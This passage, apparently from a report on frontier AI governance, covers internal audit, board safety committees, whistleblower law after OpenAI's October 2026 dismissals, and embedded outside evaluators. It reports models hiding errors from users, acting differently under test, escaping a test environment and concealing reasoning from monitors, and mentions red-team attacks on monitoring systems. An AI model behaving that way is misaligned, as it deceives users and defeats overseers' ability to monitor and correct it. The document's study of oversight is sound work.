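The most serious limit at present is probably that few people understand both frontier AI and internal audit. Schuett therefore recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in audit. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both need an audit unit if they sell shares to the public, but the auditors could spend all their time on revenue figures. Schuett's three lines article, written in 2022, found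 that most big technology companies already had internal auditors, who often neglected the risks that AI posed to society.

### Setting up the audit team

According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer that accepted the case for internal audit would then have to decide what the auditors examine, whom they work for, how often they return to the same subject and what they may see.

An audit can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decisions. In the invented release, auditors might check whether the hacking tests were sound, whether the company could detect and cut off an attacker, or whether the chief executive followed the rules when deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. Auditing the tests gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results soon go out of date because people keep finding new ways round filters. Auditing decisions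 is cheap, and the results stay valid longer.

Cheap audits of decisions can also miss problems. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents in 2017, when hackers broke in through a known flaw it hadn't patched. An auditor who looked only at the policies might well have been satisfied.

Gomez and colleagues favour staffing internal audit with a permanent head inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A team entirely of employees knows the systems and works within the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm is quick to hire and looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive information with it, and the firm may also hope to sell the company consulting. The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later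 shared the work with an outside firm, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

Auditors shouldn't assess safeguards they recently helped design, so a safety researcher who joins the audit team needs a cooling-off period. This rule is sensible, but it can leave the team without anyone qualified to assess a safeguard that only a dozen people in the company understand.

In most industries, auditors return to high-risk areas once a year. Risks can change faster than that at a frontier developer. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed operations closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to review the audit plan during the year, perhaps every quarter. Reviewing the plan takes little more than the head of audit's time. Auditing more often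 is much more disruptive, because each audit takes the safety team away from its own work for interviews and document requests.

They suggest yearly audits for decision-making and more frequent ones for fast-changing risks or after an incident. Auditors could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though it would offer less certainty. Software could check some controls continuously, such as who has access to an unreleased model, but someone would have to check the software.

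### What the auditors need to see

Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four kinds, shown below with their assessment of how dangerous a leak would be.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can't do without it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Work out who is responsible for what | Low |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Judge whether a safeguard is well designed | Moderate |
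| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Find out whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Check the model and its safeguards directly | Highest |

The best evidence is therefore also the most dangerous to share. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a leaked description of a filter might help people get around it.

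Developers can limit this danger without refusing access. Auditors who review policies don't need the weights, and those who do need them could work in a *clean room*, an isolated computing environment where they can examine the material but can't copy it, and where the company records everything they do. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, access to the hidden reasoning of two of its models for a limited time and number of queries. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, and rated how strong the evidence for each was.

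An auditor who can't get enough evidence should explain what was missing and offer only *limited assurance*, a weaker conclusion than the *reasonable assurance* an audit normally provides. The report is useful to a board only if the directors read the explanation as well as the conclusion.

Security is a good reason to restrict outside firms' access, but a weaker one for restricting the company's own auditors. If 300 engineers can already reach a model's weights, five auditors working under stricter monitoring add little to the risk of theft. Managers may also call a document too sensitive to share because it is embarrassing. The head of audit should therefore be able to appeal to the board when a manager refuses access.

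### What makes a board committee independent?

The committee in the hypothetical release had a report that management couldn't edit and the power to postpone the launch. A real committee might have neither, or might have members who are afraid to use them.

Members of an oversight body will hesitate to annoy a chief executive who chose them and can remove them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) compares AI companies with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors have staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest on securities, so Congress can't punish it through the budget.

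A safety committee needs money mainly to hire staff. Four part-time directors can't read thousands of pages of test logs in the week before a launch. If they have no analysts of their own, they will probably read a summary written by the people who want the launch. An internal audit unit that reports to the committee would solve much of this problem.

The committee's power also depends on whether every launch needs its approval or it can only halt a launch. Requiring approval gives it more power, particularly when management controls the information, because a committee that is too busy, divided or badly informed to act then holds up the launch instead of letting it go ahead.

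### OpenAI's committee and advisory group

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since its creation in May 2024. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that the committee's original members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several senior staff, among them the heads of security and preparedness. Those members were partly overseeing their own work. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and OpenAI board member, would chair it.

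Paul Christiano joined the committee and the nonprofit's board in September 2026. He helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and later founded a research centre that studies whether models threaten the people who make them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could cause an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A member with his expertise and opinions is less likely than most directors to accept a vague briefing. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but a committee that meets in private is hard to judge that way.

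Descriptions of the committee's power differ. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee can review management's decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". The commitment that Delaware obtained in 2025 lets the committee halt a release. Press reports describe broader powers. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* says the committee can approve or reject new models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says it makes the final decision on releases, including GPT-6 Astra. Both reports could be loosely describing a power to halt. The Chinese report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether his committee approved Astra or just didn't stop it.

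OpenAI held back Astra's successor. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is evidence that safety staff can influence a launch, at least after a summer of embarrassing incidents. But Jain's explanation didn't mention the board committee, and because management accepted the delay, it doesn't show whether the committee could impose one against management's wishes.

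Management's control over the Safety Advisory Group also weakens the committee. Caputo argues that the board needs information to check the chief executive but gets it from groups the chief executive controls. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group. The spokesperson said that one-year terms balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Caputo thinks the terms leave little time to build institutional memory, and they also let management replace an awkward member without dismissing anyone.

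Ownership creates another difficulty. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of the company's shares, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The foundation's directors may be willing to accept a long delay that reduces the value of those shares, but they are less detached than a central bank's governors.

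Even people who have worked on safety at OpenAI don't treat any single body as clearly in charge. In October 2026, three researchers OpenAI had just fired addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety.

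### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is separate from the company's board but can elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Caputo explained in 2024 that the trust's power would grow until it could determine the company's direction.

The trustees' power over directors works slowly. If they disliked a launch in June, they could replace a director in July, and the new director could argue against the next launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also given the trust a more immediate role. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company consulted the trust about changes to the policy. Before deploying a model, it also had to send the trust its decision, the report on the model's safeguards and any feedback from staff or outsiders.

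The trustees therefore had a right to good documents, but the policy didn't let them refuse the launch. Version 3.0 requires approval in some marginal-risk cases, which is a stronger power but a narrow one. Anthropic initially decides whether its case rests on what rival models can already do.

### Would any of this survive a fight over money?

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that unusual structures like these can restrain the profit motive. According to Caputo, Tallarita thinks no internal safety team or committee will last unless the company's basic structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive.

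OpenAI's board seemed to have such a power in 2023. It was the board of a nonprofit, and Microsoft had no seat on it despite having invested billions of dollars in the business. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back within days, after protests from inside and outside the company, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Caputo judges that their eventual replacements seemed less worried about catastrophic harm.

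The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees or investors accept the decision. Many of them stood to lose a great deal of money if the company fell apart. This supports Tallarita's argument by suggesting that even a power written into the company's structure may fail when enough people have a financial reason to resist it.

But the directors may also have lost because they couldn't show others why they had acted. Schuett notes reports that they believed Altman had withheld important information and lied to them, and warns that many details aren't public. He doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. Still, a written finding from an independent auditor would have given the directors something to show employees and investors.

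The crisis was also an unusually severe test, because dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everybody's shares and job. Delaying a launch by two weeks mostly threatens forecast sales, so a committee might use that smaller power regularly without provoking a revolt. But if the chief executive ignores the committee, the board's last resort is still dismissal, as it was in 2023.

Caputo responds to the failure at OpenAI by proposing to protect safety staff below the board as well. He would have the board ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness team, protect their members from removal, and set aside money for them that doesn't depend on the company's growth. A chief executive who wanted to silence them would then need the board's help. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from useful products.

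These protections would help against ordinary pressure, such as a manager who wants a more agreeable chair. They would do less in a crisis like that of November 2023, because they depend on the board, which gave way then. Caputo himself thinks that institutions alone might not be enough and that companies would still need outside regulation.

### How outside raters score company governance

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared these arrangements across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and others reviewed the scores for consistency. Each score could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard),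 and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. The equivalent figure for risk analysis was only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies haven't adopted good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

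| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |

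OpenAI's row shows the weakness described above. Its framework gives a board committee considerable power over releases but no internal auditors to check management's evidence. Across the industry, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored zero for internal audit.

The scores have several weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then came second on governance. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 changes. The scores also reflect only what the frameworks promise. Google DeepMind scored low partly because its framework refers vaguely to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Its parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit unit, but readers of the framework can't tell whether those auditors ever look at a model.

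A company can also score well for a procedure it never follows. To check for this, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the framework halted a project or substantially changed a decision. An internal auditor with access to the minutes could do this in a few days.

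## What protects safety staff who object?

Auditors and directors learn about many problems only because an employee tells them, and a company has several ways to keep employees quiet. It can dismiss them or move them to work where they will see less. It can cut off a safety researcher's access to unreleased models, leaving the researcher very little to study. Confidentiality terms limit whom employees may tell, and employees who would lose shares on leaving have a financial reason not to anger a manager. The company needn't do any of this often, because colleagues who see a prominent critic dismissed will probably become more careful, even if the dismissal was fair.

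### Exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2m in *vested equity* (shares he had already earned). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the agreement unless the company had also promised not to criticise them (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

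In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, to let staff reach the board, regulators and independent experts anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details. They may have had little to reveal, or the confidentiality agreements may have kept them from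 saying more.

Open criticism became easier at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote in a public 2026 post quoted by the newsletter thezvi that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the right to express opinions doesn't cover sharing facts. Korbak lost his job that autumn, and OpenAI said the reason was the handling of information.

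### The October 2026 dismissals

Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Staff can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI used it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that in the summer of 2026 some people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni wrote a similar draft and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

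On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

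The three safety researchers OpenAI fired each describe being given a different reason. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. He says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

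All three deny leaking anything and say the reasons they were given were a pretext. On 8 October they published a letter urging OpenAI's leaders and safety committees to keep the company's promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers about monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give more specific reasons. KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman later said that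 Signal wasn't an approved channel, that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself. So it is still unclear what Wang did wrong.

The public evidence fits at least three explanations. The researchers may have leaked secrets, in which case most companies would have dismissed them. They may have broken a rule that other employees also break, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they were a nuisance. Or they may have done nothing seriously wrong. To distinguish between the first two, we would need to know how OpenAI treats employees who criticize it less but also use disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. The messages might have settled the matter, but some no longer exist.

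Some details weaken the simplest version of each side's account. Wang had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development, but by her count 1,385 other people had too, so her signature alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal. OpenAI had authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation for which Korbak was the contact. OpenAI's policy therefore had to distinguish permitted from forbidden conversations with the same person, and such a policy is hard to make as clear as OpenAI says it was.

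The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. That hasn't happened, since METR is one of the four evaluators with which OpenAI has signed agreements. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, which the researchers had also feared. This is harder to check, because frightened people don't usually tell reporters that they are afraid. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that when the state sued in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the break-in on an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. If the case goes far enough, it may reveal internal records of how OpenAI treated employees who gave warnings.

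### Whistleblower law

Two laws already protect some AI employees, and a bill in Congress would protect more.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act; dangers arising from a catastrophic risk | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
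| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel, public authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a serious danger | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |

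SB 53's protections have two limits. First, they cover only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who notices a flaw while working on something else may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group and weakening the safeguards. Second, unless the developer has broken the act, the employee must reasonably believe a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage.

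Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned in June 2026 that agents could escape from the company's test environment. SB 53 didn't cover the break-in that followed, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law might not have protected the warning either, because an intrusion into a software company's servers is unlikely to kill anyone or cost $1bn. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's test, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. American law has used that standard for government employees for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe.

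SB 53 does help employees prove retaliation. Once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Retaliation is usually hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

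The EU directive similarly makes the employer prove that it dismissed a whistleblower for other reasons. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The report has to concern a breach of EU law, which can include a failure to reduce serious risks, because the AI Act requires this of developers of the most capable models. A bigger limitation is that most frontier researchers work in America or Britain, where they would struggle to use the directive to get a job back.

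None of these laws mentions private evaluators. If Korbak lost his job over conversations with METR, SB 53 probably didn't protect those conversations, and the federal bill wouldn't protect them either. The concerns he raised with his managers might be protected.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with four colleagues from both parties. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and then sue in federal court if the department failed to act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. For a researcher earning $500,000 a year whose case took two years, double back pay on the salary would be $2m. If the researcher had also lost $5m of unvested shares, whether the court counted those shares would matter far more than the salary award.

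The bill has 22 advocacy groups behind it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so that change should hurt its chances less than those of most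 bills.

Congress could also weaken the existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The draft had its own whistleblower protections, so employees could end up with more or less protection depending on which version passed.

### What a company could promise its staff

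Anonymous reporting channels are the most familiar protection, and SB 53 already requires large developers to provide one, though developers can go further than the law requires. Under the law, they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Major releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a quarterly summary may reach directors after the release it concerns. Anonymity also fails when few people know the facts. If someone reports that METR isn't getting enough access, and only five people work with METR, management can guess who made the report.

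A direct line to the board is faster, but it only helps if staff can use it safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company's human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. The board's investigation into Sam Altman around that time gave employees no confidential way to share information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A company could fix both problems by naming a director to receive concerns and forbidding managers to discipline anyone for contacting that director.

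The law doesn't clearly protect staff who talk to private evaluators, so a company would have to protect them by contract. Its agreement with METR, for instance, could let staff answer METR's questions through an approved channel that keeps a record. If a manager later thought an employee had said too much, a board committee could read the record and decide.

Giving written reasons for dismissal would take little effort, and would have helped a great deal in October 2026. A useful letter would name the rule, the information and the date, and the company would give it to both the employee and a board committee before the dismissal took effect. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but privacy mainly protects the employee, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. A better objection is that the details might be secret or might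 warn the real leaker. In that case, the employee could get a shorter letter while the committee saw all the details.

Banks offer a model for protecting the head of safety. International guidelines from the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, call for the board or its risk committee to approve any dismissal of a chief risk officer. The bank should also disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI company's version should also cover transfers and large budget cuts, because a chief executive who can't dismiss the head of safety could still leave them with a senior title and no real work.

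That wouldn't have covered Korbak, Balesni or Wang, who didn't run the safety department. A board committee could also review the dismissal of any safety employee who had formally raised a concern in the previous year. Some employees would probably raise concerns just to protect their jobs, and managers would find it harder to remove people who did their jobs badly. Because a company has a few hundred safety staff at most, it could probably tolerate both problems.

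### Secrets worth keeping

Companies can't let every worried employee decide what to share. Rivals would pay a great deal for the design of a leading model, and spies may try to steal it. A few weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal. Secrecy can also serve safety, because rivals who learn that a model performs better when it hides its reasoning may copy the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's story about Astra "confused", but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

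The law already lets staff reveal trade secrets to governments in some cases. America's Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. The EU directive also allows whistleblowers to reveal trade secrets when they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose a breach. Neither rule does much to protect staff who report a danger that isn't illegal.

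Anthropic's rules for METR come closer to serving both aims. The company has told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it considers especially likely to leak. Employees at least know what they may not discuss. But the dismissed OpenAI researchers were mainly worried about new architectures, so the same rule would have stopped them from explaining that concern in detail.

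A narrower exception could cover that case. Two or three named evaluators could examine a new architecture on the company's premises, take no copies, and report only whether people could still monitor the model. For less sensitive material, such as the proposal that Balesni says he stripped of secrets before sending it to Greenblatt, the company could appoint a reviewer with two working days to object. After that the employee could send it, and the company would have a copy of what it had allowed the employee to share.

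## Can outside evaluators work inside the companies?

Safety staff would find it easier to raise a concern with outsiders who already worked in the building and had permission to hear it. Embedded evaluators could fill that role, because they work for an independent body but see much of what a developer's employees see. Their main job is to check the company's safety claims independently. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by late November both had made agreements with some, on very different terms.

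### Why look beyond the finished model?

Outside evaluators used to get much less access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access over the next year, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that by 2025 it was giving METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. Tests like these can show what a model does when a tester gives it a task, but they reveal little about how the company trained it or what it has been doing inside the company since.

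Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to detect *scheming*, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It proposes a *training-run assessment*, in which outsiders examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the tasks and rewards the model trained on, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading people they are necessary.

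There is still evidence for its argument. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An outsider could read those instructions in the training records. With access to only the finished model, they would have to rely on a test to reveal the habit, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

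Several arrangements fall between a short test and an embedded team. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

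Short placements came next. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms at OpenAI. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers had no right to disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, a drawback of three-week placements.

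### The September pledges and Anthropic's programme

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the progress of AI models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as calling this "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic later described Amodei's first step as a commitment to "stronger independent, third-party assessment of our models and safety practices".

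Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access of this kind. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

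Those terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information, may publish without approval, and will have the same right as METR to challenge redactions.

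According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question really depends on them. The embedded team can't share its work with other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects. Anthropic's fear of leaks is reasonable. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

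The programme produced a report within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, one of the three longer-term risks. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

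So readers know roughly how much is missing, but they mostly can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement. This is still better than trusting Anthropic's. In its assessment of four companies earlier that year, METR had reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Deeper access seems to have given METR better evidence but less freedom to publish it. Disputes like this will probably recur, because the details that best show how fast a company is automating its research would also help its rivals automate theirs.

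### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with four organisations. The table lists their tasks as OpenAI and Apollo described them in posts that Zvi quotes. Transluce is a research group that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Length and publication |
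|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | How has a model misbehaved in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did the company's monitors miss? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records for that run | First of two planned assessments; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
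| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

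Apollo's task is the most ambitious. It will test whether training gave the model any incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. A safety case for using a model internally would need favorable answers to all four questions. If a model had an incentive to deceive and could hide its reasoning, its clean record inside the company would be weak evidence that it was safe.

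OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to UA.News, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

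The rules about employees matter most when an employee has bad news to report. Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list wants to tell Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with the engineer, who therefore can't easily stay anonymous. Apollo can then publish the claim only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI provides a formal *attestation* that the claim is true. Monitoring records might establish the facts, unless they concern a model or a period outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public might never learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

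Attestations are defensible because employees can be wrong about a system they don't run, and a formal company statement is stronger evidence than a casual remark. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend because, after the October dismissals, few employees are likely to volunteer for a conversation if the company has to be notified first.

### Does the pilot keep the promise?

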